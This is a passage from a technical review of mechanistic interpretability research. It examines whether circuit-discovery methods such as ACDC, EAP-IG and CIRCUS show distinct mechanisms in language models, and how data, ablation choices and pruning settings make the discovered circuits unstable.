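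However, these numbers probably describe more than the band-specific edges. From the smallest model to the largest by parameter count, the gains were 0.122, 0.304, 0.450, 0.513 and 0.756, and the differences in accuracy between the core and the complete circuit were 0.12, 0.30, 0.45, 0.51 and 0.76. This close match suggests that the test added every circuit edge outside the core, including edges that several conditions share. If so, transfer efficiency measures how well whole circuits transfer. The results would still be evidence against a separate mechanism for each band, but they would not show that an edge found in only one band helps in other bands.

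Repeated searches give clearer evidence about those edges. A mechanism for rare words should reappear when the search is repeated on rare words, but only 1–2% of band-specific edges appeared in all three extractions for their band, compared with 57–82% of the edges in the universal core. Band-specific edges also score 0% when they run alone, but this is weak evidence. If the core carries out an indispensable step, any set of edges would fail without it.

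The universal core is not enough either. It retains 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70M and only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. Relaxing the requirement to edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovers at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model from 160M up. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rises from about 0.12 to at least 0.87. These majority edges still vary somewhat from band to band, with an average overlap of 0.656 in that model, so they are largely shared but do not form one fixed circuit.

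### A small advantage that remains

In all five models, the added edges helped their own condition slightly more than the others, by 0.016 to 0.029. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to resampling ablation, because the advantage disappears when they set the other edges to zero instead.

In the three largest models, zero ablation is a poor test of whether a circuit's own band has an advantage. The added edges raised accuracy by at most 0.004, so an advantage of 0.02 could not have appeared. Mean ablation kept more of the signal. With it, the advantage was not statistically significant in any model, but the estimates for the three largest were 0.048 to 0.069, larger than under resampling. A small real advantage is therefore still possible, but it would be far smaller than expected if each band had its own mechanism.

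### Keeping edges or keeping components

The result of a transfer test depends on what counts as running "only the circuit". Suppose a search keeps the edge from head A to head B and rejects the edge from A to head C. Edge-level evaluation sends A's normal signal to B and a corrupted one to C. Component-level evaluation, which Bayat Makou and colleagues call source-level, sends A's normal signal to both, because A belongs to the circuit.

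The universal core scores between 0.12 and 0.62 at edge level, depending on the model, and between 0.51 and 0.99 at component level. Scoring at component level inflates the result by 0.22 in Pythia-70M and by 0.85 in Pythia-1.4B, so in the largest model a core that hardly works by itself gets an almost perfect score.

Component-level evaluation also cannot distinguish two circuits whose edges come from the same set of source components. It keeps the same signals for both, so they get identical scores however different their edges are. A successful transfer at component level may therefore depend on edges that neither search selected.

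### Exchanging internal signals between prompts

Another way to compare conditions is to exchange activations within the full model, without using the circuits. An interchange intervention is activation patching between two prompts, and here it copies the residual-stream vector at the last position from one run to the other. If the receiving run then produces the other prompt's target word, the vector carried the answer in a form the rest of the network could use.

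Bayat Makou and colleagues did this for every pairing of frequency bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied vector at least 94% of the time, and this rate differed by at most 0.004 between prompts from the same band and prompts from different bands. The output never followed vectors copied in the first three layers, so the test distinguishes layers that carry the answer from those that don't.

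But the best results came late in the network, at layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M and layer 11 of 12 in Pythia-160M. By then the model may already have found the target word. The test shows that the bands share a format for the answer, but the model could still reach that answer in different ways. Exchanging earlier signals, such as the one that encodes where the five words appeared before, would test the mechanism more directly.

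The bands do differ in timing. Applying the model's last step to the residual stream after each layer shows which word the model would choose at that point. For common words, the prediction settles after 61–72% of the layers, and for rare words after 78–90%. The cause of this delay is unknown, but it could be a real effect of word frequency on a single mechanism.

### A control in which two rules exist

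Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists if the tests could not have detected one. The researchers therefore also trained the small transformers described earlier, which had to copy from the prompt under one cue and answer from memory under the other.

Seven of ten models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating the attention heads in the last three layers impaired copying but not the memorised answers, while ablating the MLP blocks did the reverse. The researchers then ran ACDC on these six.

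| Measure | Copying task, by word frequency | Two-rule control |
|---|---|---|
| Edge overlap, same condition | 0.39–0.80 | 0.79 |
| Edge overlap, different conditions | 0.37–0.76 | 0.21 |
| Transfer efficiency | 0.81 to 0.97 | −0.06 |

The two rules' circuits overlap by 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone. The negative transfer efficiency means the edges for one rule slightly reduced accuracy on the other.

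The control shows that the method can detect two mechanisms, but it is an easy case because one rule runs mainly through attention heads and the other through MLP blocks, in models with only four layers. Two naturally learned mechanisms might share most of their components and differ in a few signals, and this control does not show that the same tests would separate them.

### A second task and the limits of the tests

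Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the main analyses on subject–verb agreement. In a prompt such as "The curtains near the scaffold", the model must prefer "are" to "is" even though the nearer noun is singular. On the three bands with matched word lengths, transfer efficiency was between 0.94 and 0.99, and the edges found in at least three of five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Circuits for rarer nouns were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models, circuits transferred better from common to rare nouns than the reverse. The asymmetry in the copying task is therefore not a general effect of word frequency.

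One of the five models, Pythia-410M, did show a statistically significant advantage of 0.019 for a circuit's own band on this task. The researchers did not repeat the interchange interventions for agreement, so the evidence is narrower than it is for copying.

The copying test could reliably detect only advantages of at least 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. The true limit may be higher, because that estimate treats 15 comparisons per model as independent although they share circuits and data. ACDC also keeps or removes each edge for the whole prompt. If two bands used the same edge at different positions, their circuits would look the same and transfer would look better than it should. The importance of the shared edges was spread over positions differently in different bands. The difference was tiny but statistically reliable, and nobody has tested whether it affects the output.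 Edges between whole components also don't show whether different features inside one MLP block handle rare and common words.

Successful transfer counts against a separate mechanism for each band, but it cannot show that copying has only one mechanism. If a model had two parallel pathways for copying and used both on every word, rare or common, any circuit containing either pathway would transfer perfectly. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They consider it established that repeated searches are unstable and that different circuits can be functionally equivalent, but only possible that the model contains several independent pathways. They write that testing this possibility would take targeted ablation of multiple circuits.

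### Prompt families in the "Mary" task

Word frequency was deliberately chosen as a variable unlikely to reveal two mechanisms, because copying a word requires the same rule whether the word is rare or common. Changing the sentence structure is more likely to require a different rule.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each sentence of the "Mary" task. Their method, ACC++, explains why an attention head attends to a particular word. If x is the residual-stream vector at the head's current position and y the vector at the position it attends to, the score before normalisation is

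xᵀΩy = Σ (x·uₖ) σₖ (vₖ·y)

where Ω is the head's combined query–key matrix, uₖ and vₖ are pairs of directions obtained from it, and σₖ is the strength of each pair. Since x and y are sums of what earlier components wrote, the score breaks down into contributions from single components along single directions. ACC++ removes the largest contributions one by one until the head's attention falls below a threshold. The contributions it had to remove become the edges of the circuit, and the method then repeats the procedure for the attention heads that sent them.

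In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear families, one for sentences where the correct name comes first and one for sentences where it comes second. In Pythia-160M, they grouped by the wording of the sentence instead, so the families depend on the model as well as the task.

Families of circuits are structural evidence, which the copying experiments show can be misleading, but Franco and colleagues also examined the signals. Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small copies the right name in both families, but the signals that direct it differ sharply. When the right name comes second, four earlier heads mark it with a signal labelled "second item in a parallel pair", and the copying head responds to that signal. When the right name comes first, that signal would mark the wrong name, so the head relies on more general cues about repeated or parallel structure.

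This is a better case for two mechanisms because the intermediate variables are different, but it is only a partial one because both families use the same head for the final copying step. It is better described as one copying step with two ways of choosing the name than as two separate routes from input to output. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already reported subtle differences between the same two name orders, using features from sparse autoencoders.

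The evidence that the signals differ is stronger than the evidence for their labels. A language model wrote and judged the labels, and 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable by Franco and colleagues' statistical test. The detailed comparison also uses only one representative circuit per family. ACC++ explains attention but does not trace what caused an MLP block to write a signal. Removing the "second item" signal from the intact model would test the interpretation directly. If the interpretation is right, accuracy should fall when the correct name comes second and stay about the same when it comes first.

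Franco and colleagues found a similar mixture across languages in mGPT, a multilingual model. Circuits for the English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of the task grouped first by name order and then by language. Circuits for different languages shared many components but often used different signals. Comparing only the components of two circuits can therefore miss differences in the signals passed between them.

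### The same repetition after different prompts

Language models sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, asked whether this always happens in the same way. They gave Pythia-1.4B the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 ordinary sentences and kept the roughly 82% that led it to loop. They then built a second set of prompts that presented each looping phrase twice. The model produced the same repeated text in both conditions.

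After ordinary text, the model gave the repeated words a high probability from the start. After the doubled phrases, the probability began much lower and rose steeply over the first few repetitions. Two heads favoured the repetition in both conditions, but they peaked later after ordinary text. A third head favoured it strongly only after ordinary text, and a fourth only after doubled phrases.

When the researchers made the model choose at random among its more likely next words, its output after doubled phrases stayed close to the original loop, as long as the prompt already contained several repetitions. After ordinary text, the model still tended to repeat itself but often repeated different text.

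Bayat Makou and colleagues cite this study as an example of genuine specialisation. The evidence suggests specialisation but doesn't establish it. Mahaut and Franzon measured which words each head's output favoured, using a mapping they had trained for the purpose, but did not ablate the heads. A head can favour the repeated word without influencing the answer much. The changes in confidence and in the response to random choice are both changes in the output, and one mechanism could produce them in response to the different text in the two kinds of prompt.

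Mahaut and Franzon propose a shared mechanism alongside the separate ones. Once ordinary text has led to a couple of repetitions, the prompt contains the same kind of pattern as the doubled phrases, and the shared heads become active. In Pythia-70M the two conditions looked more alike, with the same two heads dominant in both. An ablation could test the proposal. Removing the head active only after ordinary text should stop loops after ordinary text without affecting those after doubled phrases, and the reverse should hold for the other head.

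### Circuits that recur and circuits that are specific

The comparisons so far have been between conditions within a task. If circuits identify mechanisms, they should also recur across examples of the same task and differ between tasks that require different computations. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured both properties in five models on six tasks, including addition, the "Mary" task and school science questions.

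For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked the model's nodes with EAP-IG and took the top 10% as that example's circuit, Cᵢ. The task's circuit, S, contains the nodes that appear in at least half of these. Reuse is the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

reuse = average of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ| over the examples

When the nodes were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, median reuse was 88.6%. When the nodes were single MLP neurons, it was 3.9%.

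Specificity compares the damage from ablating different circuits. If D(A, B) is the drop in accuracy on task A after ablating the circuit for task B, then

specificity gap = D(A, A) − average of D(A, B) over the other tasks B

For attention heads and MLP blocks, removing another task's circuit did about as much harm as removing the task's own, with a difference of 0.7 percentage points. For neurons, removing the task's own circuit did far more harm than removing another task's.

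The coarse circuits are alike largely because they contain the same MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks are about 4% of the nodes but up to 41% of a circuit, and in the two Gemma-2 models they make up more than 90% of the EAP-IG circuits. An MLP block takes part in many computations, so ablating it hurts performance on many tasks. Finding the same blocks in two circuits is therefore weak evidence that the model solves both problems in the same way.

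The search method also affected these circuits more than the task did. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, whereas circuits found for the same task by EAP-IG and relevance patching, another attribution method, overlapped by only 0.23. The specificity gap for heads and MLP blocks was still small with relevance patching, at 5.4 points.

Different examples may still share a mechanism even though their circuits reuse few neurons. A 10% circuit contains about 23,000 to 35,000 neurons in these models, so 3.9% of it is still roughly 900 to 1,400 neurons. Removing the recurring neurons usually did much more damage than removing the same number of random ones. Some of the non-recurring neurons probably handle content, since questions about magnets and plants need different facts even if the procedure for answering is the same. Wu and Barez also found that scores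 from a single example are noisy.

These results show that counting mechanisms at a single level of detail is unreliable, because different computations can look the same in coarse circuits and one computation can look like many in fine ones.

### When "two mechanisms" is justified

The first requirement for claiming that a model handles two kinds of input by different mechanisms is that results differ clearly more between conditions than between repeated searches within one condition. The copying task barely meets this requirement, with gaps of a few hundredths, while the two-rule control meets it easily.

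Each circuit should then fail on the other's condition when only its selected edges run. Both circuits need to work well on their own condition and be of similar size. Otherwise, extra edges in one circuit, harder inputs or a general loss of accuracy could explain the failure.

Running a circuit in isolation can still change what its components do, so the strongest evidence comes from the intact model. If the mechanisms differ, ablating the part unique to the first circuit should impair the first condition and spare the second, and ablating the part unique to the second circuit should do the reverse. Both results are needed because one alone may only show that one condition is easier to disrupt. If the ablations and the transfer tests both separate the conditions, "two mechanisms" is a fair description even when nobody yet knows what rules they follow.

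Evidence about the signals can then identify the rules and reveal different mechanisms that run through the same heads. When mechanisms share heads, there may be no distinctive components to ablate, so the test has to remove or exchange particular signals. Such a test would now be worthwhile for the prompt families. For repetition, the next step is to ablate the heads that appeared specific to each condition.

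All of this concerns behavior across different inputs. Even a model that passes every test might use only one of its mechanisms on any given prompt, as the two-rule models presumably do. To claim that two mechanisms contributed to one prediction, researchers need to intervene on the model as it processes that prompt, for example by ablating one pathway while holding the other's signal at its normal value.

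## Why the discovered circuit changes with data and method

Repeated searches for the copying circuit gave different results even when only the sample of prompts changed. Even if there is only one mechanism, the discovered circuit can vary with the sample, the wording of the prompts, the kind of ablation, errors in gradient scores, how a method combines scores across prompts, the threshold for keeping an edge, the search order and, in attribution graphs, the errors of the substitute model.

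### A circuit as a statistical estimate

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, much like the result of an opinion poll. For a prompt x and a corrupted version x′, they define the importance of an edge e as

S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, with e's signal from x′) − Y(x, with e's own signal)

where Y is the performance measure, such as the logit margin. For one fixed pair of prompts this number is exact. A circuit for a whole task, however, depends on the average of S over every prompt that belongs to the task, and researchers can only average over a sample. A selection rule then turns the averages into a list of edges. That last step can magnify small errors, because an edge is either in the circuit or out of it.

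In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues calculated each edge's effect, S, exactly on individual prompts from two tasks. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. When they used EAP's gradient estimates instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

The averages are still useful. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean, so an edge far above the cut-off will stay there. But two edges whose true averages differ by 3% can easily swap ranks, and if the cut-off falls between them, the circuit changes.

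Some of the variation is real, since an edge can matter more in one sentence than in another. Méloux and colleagues distinguish this intrinsic variation from the noise that gradient estimates add. They treat sensitivity to the researcher's choices, such as the kind of ablation, as a separate problem. They don't calculate how much each contributes to the total variation.

### Different prompts for the same task

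To measure how sampling affects whole circuits, they ran EAP-IG repeatedly on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were the "Mary" task, subject–verb agreement and completing a year with a later one. In one experiment they built 100 datasets by bootstrap resampling, which draws prompts at random from the original dataset and allows repeats, and searched each dataset for a circuit. In another they generated new datasets for the same task, and in a third they paraphrased the prompts.

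The table gives the average edge overlap for the five combinations of model and task that appear in all three experiments.

| Model and task | Resampled prompts | New prompts | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, "Mary" | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama, "Mary" | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-Instruct, "Mary" | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama, years | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-Instruct, years | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

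Paraphrasing changed the circuits much less than resampling did. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that the general mechanism is fairly robust to wording, while individual edges vary with the sample.

The two experiments may not be directly comparable, though. Resampling prompts from one dataset should affect a circuit search no more than replacing the dataset, yet it had a much larger effect. On the "Mary" task, the Llama circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts after resampling, but on only 15% with new datasets. Repeated prompts alone are unlikely to explain a fourfold difference, so the experiments probably differed in some other way too.

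Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. Of the eight combinations with published resampling results, only GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement meets this standard, with an average overlap of 1.00. In a separate comparison of settings, most of the circuits for that model and task had only one edge, which probably explains the perfect score. The standard is also hard for small circuits to meet, since two seven-edge circuits that share six edges overlap by only 0.75.

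Chen and colleagues made an even smaller change to the data by running EAP on "Mary" sentences that differed only in the names, for example with "Alice" and "Bob" in place of "John" and "Mary". The circuits differed, and their overlap fell as EAP kept more edges. Chen and colleagues argue that a unique mechanism should give the same circuit whatever the names are.

However, the overlap fell as more edges were kept, which suggests that the ranking is partly stable. If the disagreement were spread evenly through the ranking, the overlap would tend to rise, because two larger selections share more edges by chance. The fall means that the searches' rankings matched more closely among the highest-scoring edges than further down the list. Each name also has its own internal signals, which enter directly into EAP's scores, so changing the names can reorder weak edges even if the model follows the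 same rule.

### The signal that replaces the original

Changing the replacement signal changes what an ablation measures. Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts in GPT-2 small by adding random noise to the token vectors, at strengths from 0.01 to 5. The circuits changed with the strength, and their overlap was most erratic at around 0.2. Weak noise reveals the components that respond to small changes in the input, and strong noise reveals those that respond to large ones, so two different circuits can both be correct, each for the size of change it was tested with.

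Changing the replacement signals can also make circuits look more different than they are. For the year task in Llama-Instruct, EAP-IG found 28 edges when the original signals were replaced with average signals, and 16 when they were replaced with signals from corrupted prompts. The two circuits have an overlap of 0.571, which equals 16 / 28, so all 16 edges of the smaller circuit must belong to the larger one.

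The capital-city study shows that a common control can fail to reveal this dependence. Yavuz gave each question two options, such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". Zeroing the 12 selected neurons lowered the margin, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. Many researchers would accept that control as sufficient. The same neuron had the strongest effect on all ten questions, even after Yavuz swapped the two options.

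Yet these neurons supply a near-constant signal, so substituting their values from other capital-city questions had almost no effect, whether or not the other question had the same correct letter. Selecting neurons by zeroing them favours those that supply a constant the answer needs. Random neurons are a poor control for this because few of them supply such a constant.

The neurons that Yavuz selected by zeroing for the two-step questions behaved differently. In Qwen3-1.7B, zeroing them lowered the margin by a median of 1.31 times its original size, and replacing their values with those from an unrelated question lowered it by 1.37 times, so these neurons do seem to carry information that differs between questions. A group can therefore pass the random-neuron control whether or not it carries information specific to the question, and replacing its values with those from a similar question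 helps distinguish these cases.

The score of a finished circuit depends on such choices too. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, which found that common faithfulness metrics are sensitive to how researchers run the evaluation. The scores of the copying circuits, for example, depended on whether the test kept edges or whole components. Researchers can't use faithfulness scores from two studies to decide which circuit is better unless both studies ran the same test.

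### Estimates, averages and cut-offs

Gradient methods introduce both noise and bias, and adding prompts reduces only the noise. If edge attribution patching (EAP) underestimates an edge because the gradient is near zero at the clean signal, it may do so on every prompt. Averaging over a larger dataset would then give a more precise estimate that is still too low.

The circuit a method finds can depend as much on how the method combines scores across prompts as on the scores themselves. Suppose one edge has an effect of 10 on one prompt in ten and no effect on the others, while another has an effect of 0.5 on every prompt. The first edge has the higher mean (1 against 0.5) but the lower median (0 against 0.5). Ranking edges by mean would therefore favor the edge with a large effect on a few prompts, and ranking by median would favor the edge with a small effect on all of them.

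On the year task in Llama-Instruct, changing only how EAP-IG combined scores changed most of the circuit. Méloux and colleagues report that EAP-IG found 10 edges when it used corrupted signals and took the median of the scores. This circuit's overlap with the 28-edge circuit was 0.086, which implies that they share three edges. The 16-edge circuit, which was found the same way but with the sum of the scores, lies entirely inside the 28-edge one, so at least seven of the median circuit's ten edges are missing from it.

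The low overlap between these circuits is weak evidence that a task has several sufficient circuits, because none of them reproduces the model's behaviour very well. Five circuits for the year task, with 10 to 23 edges, all disagreed with the model on 20% of prompts. Five for the "Mary" task, with 3 to 12 edges, all disagreed with it on 69%. When such different circuits make identical errors, the signals patched into the rest of the network may determine the output, with the circuits contributing very little.

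In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues simultaneously varied the prompts, ablation, estimator, aggregation and pruning, and obtained 330 circuits for the year task. Together, these circuits used only 464 of the network's 32,491 edges, whereas 330 random selections of 20 edges each would have used nearly 6,000. The most frequent edge, from a late MLP block to the output, was in 91.5% of the circuits, and about half of the 464 edges were in at least 10% of them. The different methods therefore select different edges, but largely from the same small part of the network.

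### The order of the search

ACDC's result can depend on the order in which it tests edges, and within a layer it goes through the attention heads by index, which is arbitrary. Chen and colleagues shuffled the heads within each layer and ran ACDC repeatedly on the "Mary" task with the threshold fixed at 0.00398.

| Replacement signal | Average edges | Edges in every circuit | Edges in any circuit | Average accuracy |
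|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled | 353 | 174 | 608 | 90.8% |
| Zero | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 | 87.5% |

Chen and colleagues correctly conclude that ACDC does not determine a unique circuit, but a substantial part of the result can still be independent of the order. About half of an average circuit appears in every ordering when ACDC replaces signals with resampled ones, compared with only about a seventh when it replaces them with zeros.

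The order in which edges are removed can matter because one edge backs up another, as in the toy example. It can also matter when two edges simply add to the same total, because ACDC measures damage by KL divergence, which for small changes grows roughly with the square of the change. Suppose removing one edge raises the divergence by 0.002. Removing a second, equal edge doubles the change in the output and raises the divergence to about 0.008. The first increase is below the threshold of 0.00398, but the second is about 0.006, which is above it. ACDC therefore removes the first edge and keeps the second, although the two are equally important and neither backs up the other.

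### Errors of the substitute model

Attribution graphs can also vary because they describe a substitute model, which can change while the original network stays the same. Suppose a network goes from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin", but the transcoders have learned no feature for "Texas". That part of the signal ends up in an error node, and the rest of the graph may appear to link "Dallas" directly to "Austin". Another set of transcoders might split "Texas" into two features, one for the state's cities and one for its government, so that the graph appears to contain two routes.

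Researchers have to intervene on the original network to find out whether an apparent shortcut or second route exists, because repeating the analysis with the same transcoders will reproduce the transcoders' errors.

### Voting on each component

Anani and colleagues try to remove unstable components from the result. Their method works with any search algorithm and has four steps:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with a fixed probability, for instance 0.95, and run the search on what is left. Repeat this 1,000 times with different random deletions.
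2. For each component, count the share of runs that include it.
3. If this share is reliably above a threshold τ, such as 0.90, certify the component as "in". If the share of runs that exclude it is reliably above τ, certify it as "out". Otherwise abstain.
4. Build the circuit from the components certified as "in".

"Reliably" refers to a statistical test. A separate batch of runs gives a provisional answer about whether a component belongs in the circuit, and the 1,000 new runs are used to test that answer. The test corrects for the number of components, so the chance of wrongly certifying even one is at most 0.1%.

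The guarantee concerns edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, deletes or replaces one example. With deletion probability p, the decisions are protected against up to

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

edits. For the "Mary" task, τ was 0.90 and p was 0.95, which gives r = 9. The formula follows from a simple argument. If someone edits nine prompts, a random subsample omits all nine with probability 0.95⁹ = 0.63. The edits can therefore affect at most 37% of the subsamples. An edge that was in 90% of the circuits will still be in at least 53%, so the majority still includes it. With a tenth edit, the lower limit falls just below half.

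As the theorem is worded, a certified edge stays certified after the edits, which would require its share to remain above 90%, but the proof shows only that the majority vote stays the same. If the share fell to 53%, the method would abstain.

Anani and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small, using EAP-IG to search for circuits, and on image classifiers including ResNet-101. In the classifiers, a circuit is a set of channels supposed to recognise one class of object. The table compares ordinary and certified circuits, each at the size where it was most accurate. ImageNet is a standard collection of photographs, and ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because they mislead classifiers.

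| Test | Full model's accuracy | Ordinary circuit: size, accuracy | Certified circuit: size, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, "Mary" | 100% | 30.0%, 100% | 12.9%, 100% |
| GPT-2 small, years | 100% | 4.0%, 100% | 1.0%, 100% |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 78% | 70.0%, 83% | 33.6%, 95% |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet-A | 7% | 40.0%, 60% | 34.2%, 94% |

The certified circuits are smaller and at least as accurate. On images they also beat a plain majority vote over the same number of subsamples, so leaving out doubtful components adds a benefit beyond averaging. When Anani and colleagues repeated the procedure with 40 different sets of random deletions, the image circuits overlapped by 0.973 on average. The original photographs were the same each time, so this number measures only how much the choice of deletions affects the circuits.

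High accuracy in this image test is doubtful evidence that a circuit explains the model well. On ImageNet-A, the full model has 7% accuracy and the certified circuits have 94%, so the circuits don't reproduce the model's behaviour. The test gives each class's circuit only images of that class, so a circuit that predicted "crocodile" for every image would get a perfect score for crocodiles. Higher accuracy may therefore partly reflect a stronger bias towards the class.

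In the language experiments, each task had 100 prompts. The deletion probability for the year task was 0.99, so an average subsample contained one prompt. At that rate, 37% of the subsamples would contain none, and their votes would depend on how the search handles an empty dataset. The resulting certificate covers 50 edits, enough to replace half the prompts with unrelated text. An edge that keeps its majority after those edits may be central to the year task, or it may score highly on almost any text. Comparing certified circuits across several tasks would help distinguish these explanations.

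### Stable circuits can be wrong

A circuit can be stable because the method makes the same mistake every time. In the toy backup example, EAP gives both pathways a score of zero. If every prompt worked this way, all 1,000 subsamples would exclude both pathways, and the voting method would certify both as "out". The certificate would be valid for EAP's decisions but wrong about the network. The capital-city neurons are a milder case. Their ranking hardly varied between questions, although they carried no detectable information about any particular city.

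Conversely, a real pathway can look unstable because the model seldom uses it. Suppose 10 of 100 prompts rely on a second pathway, and each subsample deletes each prompt independently with probability 0.95. A subsample then contains at least one of the ten with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Even if one such prompt were enough for the search to find the pathway, it would appear in only 40% of the circuits, and the method would abstain. The certified circuit would therefore leave out the pathway that matters most for those ten prompts.

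Abstention can also remove channels that the model regularly uses. For the class "digital watch", Anani and colleagues found that the certified channels responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the channels without a stable vote responded to hands and wrists, which they regard as spurious cues. But a classifier may well rely on wrists to recognise watches, and an explanation that omits them would then make it look less dependent on spurious cues than it is. Anani and colleagues warn against treating a certified circuit as a complete account of the model's behaviour.

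Instability, where the discovered circuit changes with the data or method, is weak evidence that a prediction has several mechanisms. Méloux and colleagues distinguish it from non-identifiability, where more than one circuit would remain possible even with unlimited data. Using more prompts and exact scores can reduce instability but cannot remove non-identifiability. In GPT-2 small, the overlaps between circuits found on resampled data sometimes formed separate clusters. The searches may have alternated between distinct circuits, but a few edges with scores near the inclusion cut-off could produce the same pattern.

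For a single prediction, researchers can eliminate much of this variation by fixing the prompt, the replacement signals and the rule for keeping edges, and by patching each disputed edge in the original network instead of estimating its effect. Each edge then has only one score, and any remaining disagreement comes from how the searches combine edges, such as the order in which ACDC removes them. Backups and parallel pathways can cause this disagreement, but so can edges whose effects simply add. Researchers therefore still have to ablate the disputed edges together as well as separately.

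## Edges kept under some pruning settings and not others

Even with the prompt and transcoders fixed, researchers have to decide how heavily to prune an attribution graph. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) pruned the graph for one acronym prompt at four node thresholds. The graph kept 236 nodes at a threshold of 0.95, 137 at 0.9, 55 at their default of 0.8, and 27 at 0.7. They call their defaults an arbitrary compromise between preserving important paths and making the graph readable.

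Parekh's method, CIRCUS, prunes the same graph at several settings and counts how often each edge survives. The edges that survive every setting form a core, and Parekh interprets some of the others as alternative routes to the same prediction. If that is right, an analyst could find signs of a second mechanism just by changing the pruning thresholds.

### What the pruning measures

The first stage of pruning removes nodes. It ignores the signs of the edge weights and scales the weights entering each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting table of weights, then

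B = A + A² + A³ + …

gives the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length. A node's score, which decides whether it stays, is its influence on the candidate output tokens, averaged according to their probabilities. The second stage scales the remaining weights again and scores each edge as

edge score = (the edge's share of the target node's input) × (the target node's influence on the output)

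Suppose a node with an influence of 0.5 has three incoming edges, with weights 6, −2 and 2. Their shares of the total absolute weight are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so their scores are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The second edge suppresses the node but scores the same as the third, which activates it. If the first stage, node pruning, has already removed the source of the third edge, the other two have shares of 0.75 and 0.25, and their scores rise to 0.375 and 0.125. Stricter node pruning can therefore make an edge more likely to survive.

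A high score also doesn't show that an edge contributed to the answer the model gave. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes open-source software that by default builds each graph from up to ten of the most likely next tokens, so an edge can score well by promoting a token other than the model's answer.

### From several prunings to one consensus circuit

CIRCUS has four steps:

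1. Compute one attribution graph for the prompt.
2. Prune it with B different pairs of node and edge thresholds, which gives B pruning views.
3. For each edge e, calculate the inclusion frequency s(e), which is the number of views that contain e divided by B.
4. Keep the edges whose s(e) is at least τ. With τ = 1, this gives the consensus circuit, which contains only the edges found in every view.

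Computing the graph, the most compute-intensive step, happens only once. Parekh then sorts the edges into three tiers. Core edges have s(e) = 1, contingent edges have moderate inclusion frequency and high influence, and noise edges have low inclusion frequency and low influence.

To measure how much a circuit C explains, Parekh divides the influence that flows through it by the influence that flows through the complete graph E:

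influence retained = Φ(C) / Φ(E)

Like the graph itself, this number describes the substitute model and not the original network.

*The Parliament in the Model*, a blog post by the same author, describes CIRCUS as also varying the attribution technique and the example prompts, and defines "strict consensus" as inclusion in more than half of the runs. The paper varies only the thresholds and requires inclusion in every view. In an experiment with 25 views, 1,588 edges were in at least half of the views, but only 180 were in all of them.

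### The statistical method behind it

CIRCUS adapts stability selection, which the statisticians Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced in 2010. Their method repeatedly draws a random half of the data, selects variables from each half, and keeps the variables that it selects often enough. Under certain assumptions, it also limits the expected number of variables kept by mistake to

q² / ((2π − 1) p)

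where p is the number of candidate variables, q the average number selected from each half, and π the required frequency, which must be above one half. With 1,000 candidates, 20 selected each time and a required frequency of 0.9, the limit is 400 / (0.8 × 1,000) = 0.5, or half a mistaken variable on average.

Anani and colleagues can prove a guarantee about stability because they subsample the data. CIRCUS has no such guarantee because it doesn't resample any data. Its views differ only in thresholds that the analyst chose, so comparing them can't expose random error. If a transcoder error creates a false edge with a large weight, that edge survives every setting and gets s(e) = 1. Parekh acknowledges that the score measures agreement between settings, not causal correctness.

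### An example with four views

Suppose pruning one graph at four settings gives the following result.

| Edge | View 1 | View 2 | View 3 | View 4 | s(e) | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | Core |
| e2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0.75 | Contingent |
| e3 | Yes | Yes | No | No | 0.5 | Contingent |
| e4 | No | No | Yes | Yes | 0.5 | Contingent |
| e5 | No | No | No | Yes | 0.25 | Noise, if its influence is low |

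Edges e3 and e4 each have an inclusion frequency of 0.5, but no view contains both. If e4 had been in views 1 and 2 instead, the two edges would always appear together and their inclusion frequencies would still be 0.5. Distinguishing these cases requires recording co-occurrence, the fraction of views that contain both edges, which is 0 in the table and would be 0.5 in the other case.

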